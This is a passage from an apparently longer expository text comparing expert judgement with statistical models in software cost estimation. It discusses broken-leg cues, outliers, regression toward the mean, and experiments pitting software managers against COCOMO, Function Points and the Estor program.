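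Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, propose that, in general, how people compare with models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. If so, formulas could win most comparisons in which both have the same data, while estimators could still win at work. They do not specify how much context an estimator needs or how well the estimator must use it. They add that combining the two kinds of prediction can improve accuracy.

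### The broken leg

In Meehl's example, a formula gives the probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, which is 84% in Grove and Meehl's version and 90% in Recht's. But the professor has broken his leg, and anyone who knows he is in a hip cast would put the probability near zero. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for a researcher to have included them. Researchers call such a fact a broken-leg cue.

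Grove and Meehl accept that there may be so many different rare facts that a sizeable share of cases has at least one. This seems likely in cost estimation. Contaminated soil, a customer in the middle of a merger and a key programmer who has just resigned may each affect one job in a hundred, but a few dozen such facts would together affect many of a firm's jobs.

Meehl did not deny that clinicians might notice such facts, but he said somebody must record how often a clinician has been right when claiming that a case is different. If the formula has been right more often in those cases, Meehl's advice is to ignore the clinician.

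Grove and Meehl argue that where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they aren't, so overruling it must tend to be a mistake.

As Grove and Meehl acknowledge, this shows only that disagreements as a whole turn out badly. Many disagreements involve no special fact and come from poor weights or inconsistency. Suppose, to invent an example, that a formula is right in 70 of 100 cases and a clinician disagrees with it in 20. Five of those 20 involve a real broken leg, and the clinician is right in four of them. The other 15 do not, and the clinician is right in five. The clinician is then right in 68 of the 100 cases, two fewer than the formula. A clinician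 who overruled the formula only for the five broken legs would be right in 73. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest a high threshold for overruling, and say they know of no study that tested whether overruling for broken legs improves accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that people overrule formulas too readily. Dawes and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment on baseball's most valuable player award. The researchers told people, correctly, that of the candidates offered, the one whose team had finished higher in the league had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and fewer than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

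The broken leg is a safe reason to overrule the formula because anyone can confirm that the professor is in a cast, and everyone knows what a cast does to a person's movements. Grove and Meehl doubt that the facts clinicians usually rely on meet either condition. Some of an estimator's facts meet both, such as asbestos in a ceiling, which a surveyor can confirm and a contractor can quote a price for removing. A feeling that the customer will be difficult is much harder to confirm, and its effect on the cost is much harder to estimate.

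In cost estimation, a few large errors can outweigh many small ones, so a firm can't tell whether its estimator improves on the model just by counting how often the estimator was right to overrule it. The firm needs to record the model's figure, the estimator's figure, the reason for the difference and the final cost.

### How much context is enough: an illustration

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. It measures everything in percentage points of a job's cost and uses five quantities:

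- T is the variance that unobserved context adds to costs. If context typically moves a job's cost up or down by 20 points, T is 400.
- w is the fraction of the context's true effect that the expert allows for. At 1 the expert gets it exactly right, and at 0 ignores it.
- b is the expert's bias, the average amount by which the estimates are too high or too low for other reasons.
- V is the variance of the expert's inconsistency.
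- M is the variance of the model's own estimation error, which is large when the firm has few past jobs.

If these errors are independent, the model's average squared error is T + M. The expert's is T × (1 − w)² + b² + V. Both also suffer from events that nobody could foresee, which cancel out of the comparison. The expert therefore has the lower squared error when

T × [1 − (1 − w)²] > b² + V − M

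Suppose M is 100 and the expert allows for 80% of the context's effect, has a bias of 10 points, and is inconsistent by about 15 points, so V is 225. The right-hand side is then 225, and the expert needs T to be above about 234, so the context must typically move costs by more than 15 points. The table shows this case at two levels of T, followed by some variations.

| Situation | Left side | Right side | Lower squared error |
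|---|---|---|---|
| T = 400 | 384 | 225 | Expert |
| T = 100 | 96 | 225 | Model |
| T = 100, average of three equally biased experts | 96 | 75 | Experts |
| T = 100, few past jobs (M = 300) | 96 | 25 | Expert |
| T = 400, expert allows for only 30% of the effect | 204 | 225 | Model |
| T = 400, expert allows for 220% of the effect | −176 | 225 | Model |

The last row describes an ordinary mistake. If a difficult site adds 20 points to a job's cost and the estimator adds 50, w is 2.5 and the estimate is 30 points too high, whereas ignoring the site would have left it 20 points too low. Whenever w is above 2, knowing the context makes the estimate less accurate. Between 1 and 2, the expert overreacts but is still more accurate than if they had ignored the context.

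The variations also show that an expert can win without knowing much. With T at 100, averaging three experts' estimates is enough if their inconsistencies are unrelated, because it cuts V from 225 to 75. An expert can also win because the model was fitted to too few jobs. A firm that finds its estimator more accurate than its model should check how many past jobs the model was fitted to before crediting the estimator with inside knowledge.

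The assumption of independence is doubtful. Hannay, in *Better Software Effort Estimation*, cites forecasting research in which people became less consistent as the outcome became less predictable, and possibly also as they received more information. V would then tend to rise with T. In the first row of the table, V could rise from 225 to 384 before the expert lost the advantage, which leaves some room, but not much. The calculation also assumes that the expert weights the recorded features as well as the model does, and any error in those weights would count against the expert too.

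T can vary from job to job. Suppose context has no effect on nine jobs in ten but a very large one on the tenth, with an average squared effect of 1,000. T is then 100 over all jobs, and the model wins. The expert wins on the unusual jobs, by 960 to 225, but adds only bias and inconsistency on the ordinary ones. The firm would do best to use the model for ordinary jobs and the expert for unusual ones, if it can tell them apart beforehand.

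### Whether estimators can learn the size of an effect

To get w close to 1, an estimator has to learn how each kind of unusual fact affects costs. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of research on expert judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have practised in it for a long time, with prompt and clear feedback.

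In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which researchers had observed good expert performance and those in which they had observed poor performance. The good list includes weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. The poor list includes clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and student admissions staff, who most often lost to formulas in the reviews. Physicians appear on both lists, which fits the more even results from medicine. Hannay reproduces the lists and adds software estimators to the poor one.

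The lists may help with a puzzle that *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook, leaves open. Formulas match or beat experts in study after study, yet other experiments find that people judge familiar problems well when they see them in their usual form. If Kahneman and Klein are right, both findings can be true, because people learn well in some working environments but not in others.

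Feedback alone is not enough for experts to beat a formula. Grove and Meehl describe an experiment, also by Goldberg, in which judges diagnosed 861 test profiles and learned the correct answer immediately after each one. They still did not come close to the accuracy of a simple formula with equal weights. The profiles may have been too weakly related to the diagnosis for practice to help much, since even the best linear formula had a correlation of only 0.46 with it.

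Some kinds of cost estimating meet the two conditions better than others. A machine shop that quotes for similar parts every day, and learns within a week how long each one took, comes close to meeting both. A software firm may wait a year to find out how accurate an estimate was, and by then the customer may have changed the specification and much of the team may have left. Hannay reports that the accuracy of software estimates has not improved substantially in decades, and that showing estimators historical data or immediate results does not by itself make them less optimistic or more consistent.

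The feedback can also mislead because an estimate affects the project, whereas rain, as Hannay puts it, falls whatever the forecaster says. A team with a budget of 300 hours may cut features to stay within it, or use up hours it did not need, and in either case the estimate looks about right. Firms that bid for work never find out what the jobs they lost would have cost.

According to Hannay, research suggests that software estimators find good comparisons only when a new project closely resembles an old one on the surface, and that their skill transfers poorly to different projects. This limits how much their inside knowledge can help. Estimators have the most practice with routine jobs, but models also have the most data on those. On an unusual job, the estimator may be the only one who knows the decisive fact, but may never have seen how such a fact affects cost.

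## Outliers and unusual jobs

An outlier can be a past job whose cost was far higher or lower than expected, which distorts the model's estimates for ordinary jobs. It can also be a new job unlike any on record, so the model has no similar jobs to estimate from. A correction that reduces the distortion from past outliers can make estimates for unusual new jobs worse.

### An odd job in the records

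Suppose the five-job firm adds a sixth record, a job of size 30 that took 900 hours. The firm's other job of that size took 320, and nobody wrote down why the sixth job took so long. For the new job of size 32, the regression estimate rises from about 322 hours to 421, and the average of the two nearest neighbours rises from 355 to 610.

The odd job raises every regression estimate by the same amount, almost 100 hours. Its size, 30, is also the average size, so it moves the whole line up and leaves the slope at 9.8. With two nearest neighbours instead, the odd job supplies half of the estimate for any new job of about size 30 and has no effect on the estimate for a job of size 45.

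Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd (2005), in *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, give a real example from Finland. For a new project of 1,300 function points, the most similar past project had 1,282 and took 22,670 hours, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is also 22,670. The regression they fitted to the same records gives about 10,200 hours.

Outliers do more harm when they are more numerous and more extreme. In *Influence of Outliers on Estimation Accuracy of Software Development Effort*, Ono, Tsunoda and colleagues (2021) added false values to three datasets. The effect was negligible when they altered 10% of the projects by 50%, but not when they altered 20% by 100%. Regression sometimes lost less accuracy than nearest neighbours. In the example, one job in six took nearly three times as long as a matching job, so a firm with so few records should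 expect less accurate estimates.

An estimator who remembers the job may know what went wrong. Tsunoda, Monden and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Outlier Deletion Methods for Analogy-Based Cost Estimation*, distinguish jobs that really were exceptional, for example because of heavy rework, from jobs whose hours were recorded wrongly. They add that datasets rarely contain the details needed to tell them apart. If the 900 hours is a typing error for 300, the estimator can correct it. If the customer changed the specification halfway through and the new customer is unlikely to, the estimator can discard the job and estimate 322 hours. If the same customer has come back, the unusual job may be the best guide available, and its rate of 30 hours per unit of size gives an estimate of 960. The model's estimate of 421 is about 100 hours too high for an ordinary job and over 500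 too low for a repeat of the bad one.

### A job larger than any on record

Suppose a customer asks for a job of size 90, when the largest past job had size 50. Regression on the original five jobs extends the line and gives 890 hours. The two nearest neighbours are the jobs of size 40 and 50, which took 445 hours on average.

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so an estimate averaged from unscaled neighbours can never be higher than the most hours any past job took. Every job above size 50 has the same two neighbours and gets the same estimate of 445 hours, even at size 500. Very small jobs have the opposite problem, since no estimate can be lower than the fewest hours any past job took.

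Scaling by size corrects this. The two neighbours took 9.75 and 10 hours per unit of size, and the average rate multiplied by 90 gives 889 hours. But scaling assumes that effort is proportional to size. If effort instead grew as size to the power 1.2, scaling up the 500-hour job would give 900 hours when the right figure was about 1,012. The assumption matters a lot at size 90, though it would hardly matter for a job close in size to its neighbours.

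Regression also depends on an assumption about how hours increase with size. The straight line and the power formula agreed at size 32, but at size 90 the line gives 890 hours and the power formula gives 861. The firm has no job above size 50 to show which is right. Scaling can't help if the new job is unusual in some way other than size, such as using a technology that the firm has never used.

A firm can sometimes take a lower limit for the risk of a cost overrun from another kind of work. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants when no country had carried out such a programme. Consultants had put the risk of an overrun below the recorded risk for roads, bridges and railways. The official thought this made no sense, because builders have centuries of experience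 with roads and almost none with dismantling reactors. He used the transport figures as a minimum, to be revised as experience accumulated. His judgement was needed to identify the relevant records, which then supplied the number.

### What the statistical remedies cost

Analysts can limit the influence of an odd record in several ways without knowing why it is odd. The table shows some of these methods applied to the job of size 32.

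| Method | Five jobs | With the 900-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 322 | 421 |
| Regression on logarithms | 322 | 392 |
| Line with the smallest total absolute error | 325 | 325 |
| Two neighbours, plain average | 355 | 610 |
| Two neighbours, scaled by size | 327 | 651 |
| Five neighbours, scaled, odd ones removed | 326 | 319 |

Logarithms help because a log scale measures ratios. The odd job took about three times as long as expected, which is a smaller departure on a log scale than on a scale of hours. Robust fitting reduces the job's influence further. Ordinary regression squares each error, so a miss of 600 hours counts 900 times as much as a miss of 20, and the line shifts a long way to reduce the larger miss. If the analyst minimises absolute errors instead, the larger miss counts only 30 times as much, and in this example the line doesn't move at all.

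However, the robust line would have given a total of 1,830 hours for the six jobs, which actually took 2,410. If one job in six really does go wrong in this way, a firm that charges by the robust line will lose money, while ordinary regression gets the total right. Regression on logarithms has a milder form of the same problem, because its estimates are closer to the median than to the mean.

Scaling by size makes the estimate worse here because it was designed for a different problem. Using more neighbours reduces the effect of an unusual one. *A review and comparison of methods for determining the best analogies* (Chinthanet, Phannachitta and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a NASA project with an actual effort of 60 whose nearest neighbour took 324. With two, three and four neighbours, the estimate falls to 192, 144 and 120. But each further neighbour is less similar to the new job,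 and an average over all the records does not use the new job's features.

The last row of the table uses a rule that Tsunoda and colleagues proposed. It drops any neighbour whose scaled cost is too far from the median of the neighbours' scaled costs, compared with the spread of the others. The rule needs several neighbours, because two are always equally far from their median and neither can be identified as the outlier.

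Tsunoda and colleagues tested this rule and five others on three collections of software projects. They used nearest neighbours scaled by size and divided each error by the estimate or the actual effort, whichever was smaller, so that low estimates had no advantage. These are the average errors:

| Which past jobs the rule removes | 593 projects, many firms | 135 projects, one firm | 77 projects, one firm |
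|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210% | 121% | 58% |
| Those that shift a regression line most | 216% | 107% | 62% |
| The quarter that fit a robust line worst | 199% | 122% | 69% |
| Those that fit no cluster | 228% | 109% | 60% |
| Those that most affect the link between similar features and similar effort | 209% | 104% | 62% |
| Those inconsistent with similar jobs | 200% | 117% | 59% |
| Odd ones among the chosen neighbours | 182% | 110% | 59% |

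Every rule made the estimates less accurate on the smallest collection, which had the lowest error to begin with. The researchers' own rule did best on the largest collection but not on the middle one. A firm can't tell from these results which rule would suit its records, or whether any would.

Removing outliers also tended to make estimates too low, probably because most outliers are jobs that took far longer than expected. On the largest collection, the first rule lowered MAPE by 12 points but raised the error relative to the estimate by 19, so reporting MAPE alone would have shown an improvement.

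### Shrinking extreme neighbours toward the mean

A less drastic remedy is to keep the unusual job but move the estimate partway back to the average. This allows for regression toward the mean, which Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century when he found that the children of very tall parents were, on average, shorter than their parents. A project that took very few hours for its size probably had some good luck as well as a good team, and even if the next project has the same team, it may not be as lucky.

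Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg (2003), in *Effort Estimation*, adapted Galton's correction to nearest-neighbour estimates:

Adjusted rate = P + (M − P) × (1 − c)

- P is the neighbours' average rate, in hours per function point.
- M is the average rate of a larger group of broadly similar projects.
- c is the correlation, over past projects, between the neighbours' rates and the actual ones.

The adjusted estimate ranges from P, the neighbours' estimate, when such estimates have been perfectly accurate (c = 1), to M, the group average, when they have had no predictive value (c = 0). In the researchers' example, three neighbours averaged 5.7 hours per function point, the group averaged 17.5 and c was 0.5, so the adjusted rate is 11.6. For the firm with the 900-hour job, the same value of c would lower the scaled two-neighbour estimate from 651 hours to 541, which is still far too high for an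 ordinary job.

The correction reduced the MAPE on all five datasets tested. The MAPE fell from 39% to 31% on a dataset of 16 projects and from 44% to 39% on one of 20. On the other three datasets, it fell from 42% to 35%, from 154% to 106% and from 234% to 150%. In those three, c was so low that the adjusted rates were close to the overall average, which means most of the gain came from giving the neighbours almost no weight.

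Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the correlations and averages from the same projects that they then estimated, which makes the correction look more accurate than it is. The gains on the first two datasets were also much smaller than the formula predicts when its assumptions hold, at 0.29 hours per function point instead of 0.94, and 0.07 instead of 0.42. Choosing the right group for M is difficult. In the first dataset, distributed systems averaged 7.8 hours per function point and centralised ones 2.9, so the researchers gave each type its own average. Shepperd and Cartwright repeated the test on two more industrial datasets in 2005 and found a small improvement, although they first had to split one dataset into more uniform groups.

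A test on 20 projects from Argentina shows how the correction can fail. Lavazza, Morasca and Robiolo (2012), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Effort Prediction Models Based on Functional Size Measures*, had two projects that took 16,809 and 5,221 hours, while none of the others with published figures took more than 1,042. These are the estimates for those two and for one ordinary project that the neighbours had badly overestimated:

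| Actual hours | Regression | Two neighbours | Neighbours, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 723 | 408 | 2,972 | 1,574 |
| 5,221 | 387 | 2,972 | 1,488 |
| 16,809 | 1,049 | 8,600 | 4,484 |

Shrinking removed about 1,400 hours of error from the ordinary project and added 5,600 to the two huge ones. Regression did worst on those two, missing both by over 90%, because the researchers' rule for removing outliers had excluded such projects from the fit. Shrinking still reduced the average percentage error from 49% to 42%, because that average counts each project equally, though the median error rose from 26% to 36%. Lavazza and colleagues acknowledge that the correction worked in the wrong direction for the two largest projects, but they left both out of their chart of errors in hours to keep it readable.

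### Whether experts make the correction themselves

If experts allow for regression toward the mean, their estimates should vary less than the actual costs do. Jørgensen and colleagues checked this in the only two datasets they could find that contained purely expert estimates. The standard deviation of the estimates was 17% lower than that of the actual effort for 21 medium and large projects, and 30% lower for 104 small maintenance tasks. The difference was larger for the maintenance tasks, as expected, because their estimates had larger errors. The researchers conclude that professionals partly correct for regression toward the mean without knowing the formula, while the nearest-neighbour models of the time did not.

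They suggest two ways this could happen. A project leader may know that the most similar past job went unusually well for a reason that won't recur, or may simply have a typical project in mind. Only the first requires knowledge that the model lacks.

However, the evidence is thin. Experts who fail to foresee a few large overruns will also produce estimates that vary less than the actual costs. In *Factors Systematically Associated with Errors in Subjective Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Gray, MacDonell and Shepperd (1999) examined expert estimates for 77 modules of a health-care system. Estimates were at least 35% too low for 19 of the 26 largest modules and at least 35% too high for 19 of the 26 smallest. Some of this pattern is unavoidable because they grouped the modules by actual size, which the estimator may not have known. But errors this large and regular suggest that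 the estimates stayed too close to the middle.

Individuals also differ widely. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 38 software students to estimate productivity on an invented project. The two most similar projects had produced 300 and 1,100 lines of code per person-month, ten broadly similar projects averaged 1,000, and all 100 projects in the database averaged 2,000. Eight students relied only on the two most similar projects, and their estimates averaged 750. Seventeen used the average of the ten, and five moved toward the average of all 100, and their estimates averaged 1,720. The researchers then asked whether it would matter if estimates based on the most similar projects had been very inaccurate in the past. Seven of the eight who had relied on those projects said it would make no difference, although they would have had the most reason to change their estimates.

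### Rankings that change with the sample and the measure

Unusual projects also make it hard to tell which method is better. Myrtveit and colleagues studied this with simulated projects, for which they knew the right answer. They modelled effort as a regression curve with an exponent of 1.05, multiplied by a random factor, and took the curve and the amount of randomness from the Finnish data. They drew 1,000 samples of 40 projects. In each sample, they compared a regression of the correct form with unscaled nearest neighbours, estimating each project from the other 39.

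| Error measure | Samples won by regression | Samples won by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Error ÷ actual effort (MAPE) | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Error ÷ estimate | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Absolute error | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Error ÷ the smaller of the two | 91.9% | 8.1% |

The ranking almost completely reverses between the first two rows, although the projects are the same. For each error measure, the researchers chose the number of neighbours that minimised it, which favoured the neighbour-based method. With MAPE, this amounted to choosing low estimates.

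A researcher who compared methods by absolute error on a single sample of 40 jobs would also pick the wrong one by chance about 15% of the time, and most published comparisons use a single sample for each dataset. Such mistakes happen partly because extreme jobs are common in these data. Under the random variation that Myrtveit and colleagues assumed, about one job in twelve takes more than three times the median effort for its size. A sample of 40 would typically contain three or four such jobs, and a method's score depends partly on where they fall. The 900-hour job would be an ordinary part of the upper tail in these data, and removing it would give a false picture of what jobs cost.

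The simulation covers only one kind of data, with size as the only feature, and contains no experts. But it helps explain why, as Shepperd and MacDonell complain, no technique dominates and many results contradict each other. Real data show the same instability. In *DD-EbA*, Kosti, Mittas and Angelis (2010) compared two ways of choosing the number of neighbours on a standard dataset. One had the lower mean absolute error, 4,765 against 5,042, and the other had the lower median, 2,537 against 3,363. The difference was not statistically significant. A comparison between an expert and a model on a few dozen jobs can have the same problems.

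### Seeing exceptions too often

Estimators seem to have an advantage over models because they can recognise an unusual job and a model can't, but people may also think a job is unusual when it isn't. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. For 59 projects, the rating was 7 or higher. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a later article on the same research, the researchers report that they compared these 59 with 6,219 other projects and found an earlier, similar project in the same organisation or industry for every one.

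Projects that managers rated as more unique went further over budget. Each extra point on the uniqueness scale was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) was 1% for projects rated 1 and 37% for those rated 10. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if managers had been good at allowing for what made their projects different.

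The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, however, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that their analysis cannot rule this out, though they think it unlikely. Higher ratings were also associated with shifting requirements and unknowns in the design, which could plausibly make a job cost more. And a precedent somewhere in the industry isn't necessarily a good guide to cost. One manager in the Czech Republic gave the top rating to the installation of a standard warehouse package that his company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites, because he could find no local developers who had worked with it. That lack of local experience could well have raised the cost, so a sensible estimate would start from the cost at the other sites and add something for bringing in developers.

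Analysts can also be too quick to declare an exception, and they have a motive, because deleting an odd job makes a model look better. The five-job firm can test its regression line in three ways, each time estimating every job from the others:

- If the 900-hour job stays in the records, the average error is 241 hours.
- If the analyst leaves it out when fitting the line but still counts the error on it, the average is 112.
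- If the analyst deletes it altogether, the average is 14.

The second figure is a fair test of a model that ignores odd jobs, since the firm will still have to pay for the next one. The third is realistic only for a firm where nothing ever goes wrong. According to Lavazza and colleagues, Myrtveit and Stensrud warned after a 1999 experiment that the rules for removing outliers can affect which method appears more accurate. An analyst can avoid the temptation to choose a rule that favours one method by setting the rule before seeing any errors. If a firm excuses an estimator's bad miss because nobody could have foreseen the cause, it should also leave that job out of the model's score.

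## Experiments in which expert and model receive the same data

A researcher can separate better judgement from better information by giving the expert and the model the same recorded facts about each job, as Meehl's rules require. An expert who is still more accurate must have weighed the facts better, remembered more useful past jobs, or been compared with a model that suited the jobs badly. Researchers in software estimation published four experiments of this kind in the 1990s. In the two where experts were most clearly more accurate, the models were uncalibrated formulas from other organisations.

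### Two formulas from elsewhere

Those formulas were Function Points and COCOMO. Albrecht devised Function Points at IBM in 1979 so that a firm could measure the size of a system from its requirements, before anyone had written any code. Schofield, in *An Empirical Investigation into Software Effort Estimation by Analogy*, describes the 1983 version. An analyst counts five things in the requirements: inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files, and files shared with other systems. Each item earns points according to its type and complexity, from 3 for a simple input to 15 for a complex internal file. A system with 20 inputs, 15 outputs, 10 inquiries, 10 internal files and 2 shared files, all of average complexity, has

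20 × 4 + 15 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 10 + 2 × 7 = 309 points

The analyst then rates 14 characteristics of the system, such as performance demands and complex processing, from 0 to 5. The multiplier for the count is 0.65 plus a hundredth of the total rating. If the ratings add up to 40, the multiplier is 1.05 and the adjusted count is about 324. A formula fitted to past projects converts the adjusted count into an estimate of working time.

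COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model that Boehm published in 1981, starts from lines of code. One version is

Effort in person-months = 3.2 × (thousands of lines)^1.05 × adjustment

The model's estimate for a system of 200,000 lines is about 834 person-months before adjustment. Schofield reports that in 1985 Miyazaki and Mori calibrated the model to 33 other projects and arrived at a multiplier of 2.15 and an exponent of 0.94. With those values, the estimate for the same system is about 313 person-months.

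The test projects came from *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986), which used records of 15 data-processing systems from one American consulting firm. Most were written in COBOL, a language for business software, and the 15 systems averaged about 200,000 lines of code. Kemerer applied four published models without calibrating them, and their average errors ranged from 85% to 772%. One of the four, COCOMO, consistently estimated too high. Its developers later acknowledged, in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, that the original model suited custom software built to a specification and had increasing difficulty with business software.

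### Five managers and ten projects

For *Software-Effort Estimation* (1991), Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula showed ten of Kemerer's projects to five experienced software managers, each from a different company. The projects had between 39,000 and 450,000 lines of code and had taken between 23 and 1,107 worker-months. According to Jørgensen, each manager had at least ten years' experience as a software professional and a reputation among colleagues for accurate estimates.

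Each manager worked alone. They first sorted 37 project attributes by how strongly each affects effort. The researchers then presented the attributes of one project at a time, including its finished size in both lines of code and functions, and the manager estimated the effort while thinking aloud. There was no requirements document to read and no customer to ask. Jørgensen gives these results:

| Estimator | MAPE | Method |
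|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 32% | Recalled a similar past project |
| Manager B | 66% | Adjusted a standard productivity rate |
| Function Points | 107% | Formula |
| Manager C | 141% | Adjusted a standard productivity rate |
| Manager D | 146% | Adjusted a standard productivity rate |
| COCOMO | 758% | Formula |
| Manager E | 1,107% | Adjusted a standard productivity rate |

The researchers concluded that the managers were more accurate than the uncalibrated models. The average errors support this, at 298% for the managers and 433% for the formulas, but one extreme result inflates each average. Function Points was more accurate than three of the five managers. Without Manager E, the managers' average error falls to 96%, only slightly better than Function Points.

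Manager E had worked on military software and was the only one with no experience of projects like these. An average error of 1,107% means the estimates were roughly 12 times the actual effort. COCOMO was wrong in the same way because its numbers also came from other kinds of software. An expert can therefore need calibration as much as a formula does, even with ten years' experience and a good reputation.

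Managers B to E began with a rate of output and adjusted it for whatever seemed likely to speed up or slow down the work. Manager A used the function counts to recall a similar project they had once managed, and started from its effort. Manager A also had the most experience of similar projects, so the experiment can't show whether the method or the experience made the difference.

The estimates were based on the same facts about the new jobs but on different past jobs, so the data were not the same in every sense. COCOMO was based on Boehm's projects, while Manager E drew on military projects and Manager A on a store of business systems much like those in the test. Manager A's knowledge of those systems can be called expertise, but it is also information, and a model fitted to the same projects might have used it just as well.

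### Choosing the best expert afterwards

Luck helps determine which of five estimators is most accurate. A firm has to choose an estimator before it knows the costs, so if it compares its model with whichever one turned out best, it will overrate what an estimator can do for it.

In this experiment, choosing an estimator in advance by relevant experience would have meant choosing Manager A. Jørgensen cites earlier research suggesting that a firm can identify better estimators by asking who has worked on very similar projects, or who can recall a close match. Past accuracy also helps. In a study by Jørgensen and two colleagues of 20 professionals with similar backgrounds, accuracy on earlier programming tasks correlated at 0.40 with accuracy on later ones. Comparing two estimators' past errors would identify the more overoptimistic one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

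A better check on luck is to give the winner new projects, which the researchers did while testing a program that imitated Manager A.

### Estor, a copy of the best manager

Vicinanza, Prietula and Mukhopadhyay (1990), in *Case-Based Reasoning in Software Effort Estimation*, describe how they built the program, named Estor, from transcripts of Manager A thinking aloud. It works in five steps:

1. Describe the new project as a list of attributes.
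2. Retrieve the most similar stored project. Estor relies mainly on function counts, because the manager most often considered those just before recalling a project.
3. Transfer that project's effort to the new one as a first estimate.
4. Map the two projects onto each other, attribute by attribute, and list the differences.
5. Adjust the estimate with a rule for each difference.

One rule adds 20% to the estimate if the new project has a large staff and the stored project had a small one. Another doubles the estimate if the new project is two levels more complex. A third subtracts 20% if the stored project had to be highly reliable and the new one needs only low reliability. In the researchers' example, the stored project is a purchase-order system that took 25 worker-months, so the third rule reduces the estimate to 20 worker-months.

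Estor counts as a model because its last step is a fixed calculation, even though its rules came from one person's judgement. Shepperd therefore calls the approach a hybrid and contrasts it with ANGEL, his own fully automatic tool.

Estor estimated the ten original projects and Kemerer's other five, and Manager A also estimated the five new ones. Jørgensen lists average errors of 31% for the manager, 53% for Estor, 103% for Function Points and 619% for COCOMO. He describes these as results for the five new projects, but they are much more likely to cover all fifteen. The exact figure for Function Points, 102.74%, matches the one Schofield quotes from Kemerer's test of all fifteen. Mukhopadhyay, Vicinanza and Prietula (1992) also write, in *Examining the Feasibility of a Case-Based Reasoning Model for Software Effort Estimation*, that Estor's test had 15 tasks.

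If the averages do cover fifteen projects, subtracting the results for the first ten gives the results for the five new ones. For the manager this is

(15 × 30.72 − 10 × 32.0) ÷ 5 = 28%

and the same calculation gives about 93% for Function Points and 341% for COCOMO. If Manager A had come first mainly by luck, the error should have risen on new projects, but it stayed about the same. Vicinanza and colleagues report that the manager was significantly more accurate than all three rivals on these five. That is good evidence that Manager A could estimate this consulting firm's systems from a list of attributes. Five more projects from the same firm can't show how well the manager would have done anywhere else.

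### How much calibration would have changed

Vicinanza and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the actual effort from each set of estimates. Its slope is the factor by which somebody should have multiplied the estimates, apart from adding a constant in some cases. The fit shows how closely the estimates followed the actual costs after this correction. For all fifteen projects, the results were:

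| Estimator | Slope | Variation in effort explained |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 1.32 | 97% |
| Estor | 1.04 | 94% |
| COCOMO | 0.15 | 68% |
| Function Points | 0.96 | 55% |

Most of COCOMO's error therefore came from overestimating by a roughly constant factor. A firm that had noticed this and multiplied every estimate by 0.15 would have had a usable model. MAPE also exaggerated the gap between COCOMO and the manager, because it penalises underestimates less than overestimates and the manager's estimates were about a quarter too low overall.

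The manager still led after the correction, since even the best of the four models that Kemerer calibrated explained only 88% of the variation. Vicinanza and colleagues think the managers were better at allowing for factors that affect a team's productivity, which both formulas try to do with their adjustment factors. According to Schofield, Kemerer found that these adjustments added virtually nothing to the formulas' accuracy. If the experts did use these factors well, they were good at weighing recorded facts, which the reviews of clinical prediction give no reason to expect.

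However, the share of variation explained depends heavily on the largest projects, one of which took 1,107 worker-months. Schofield reports that in Albrecht's own data, function counts explained 87% of the variation in effort, but only 42% without three large projects. With fifteen projects, the manager's lead over a calibrated formula could depend on two or three of them.

### Why the copy did worse than the original

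Goldberg's formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, but Estor was less accurate than Manager A, and the transcripts suggest why. Estor sometimes applied a rule that the manager had overlooked, and its estimate was then often more accurate than the manager's. This is the gain from consistency that Goldberg observed. But when two projects differed in a way that Estor had no rule for, its estimates were much less accurate than the manager's, and these errors outweighed the gain.

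Vicinanza and colleagues were bound to miss rules because they had only ten transcripts and 37 attributes, far fewer cases than Goldberg had and more facts about each. They expected the program to improve with more stored projects and rules, but warned that without further knowledge it would almost certainly fail on very different software, such as embedded military systems.

Estor and the manager sometimes chose different past projects. This choice was the part of the manager's method that the researchers could copy least well. They could see which facts the manager looked at just before recalling a project, but the manager said very little about how the choice was made.

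### How people choose similar past jobs

*A Literature Review of Expert Problem Solving using Analogy* (Mair, Martincova and Shepperd, 2009) covers studies of professionals who used similar past cases to solve open-ended problems. The search found over 5,000 articles, of which 12 met the criteria. Participants included architects, dentists, doctors and investors. Only two of the 12 studies dealt directly with estimating effort.

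Mair and colleagues think the main difficulty is recalling the right case. They cite a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which prompting students to use an analogy raised their success at solving a problem from 20% to 75%. Researchers later found that people recall a case more easily if it comes from the same field as the new problem. This fits the five managers' results, since Manager E had no past cases from the right field.

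Psychologists generally expect experts to notice deeper similarities than novices do, such as two systems that look different but pose the same technical problem. One of the twelve studies, of architects, contradicted this. A nearest-neighbour tool compares only recorded features, not these deeper similarities. Mair and colleagues attribute the erratic results of such tools to this difference between tools and experts. Their review can't confirm that, because they excluded papers about tools unless the papers included original research on people.

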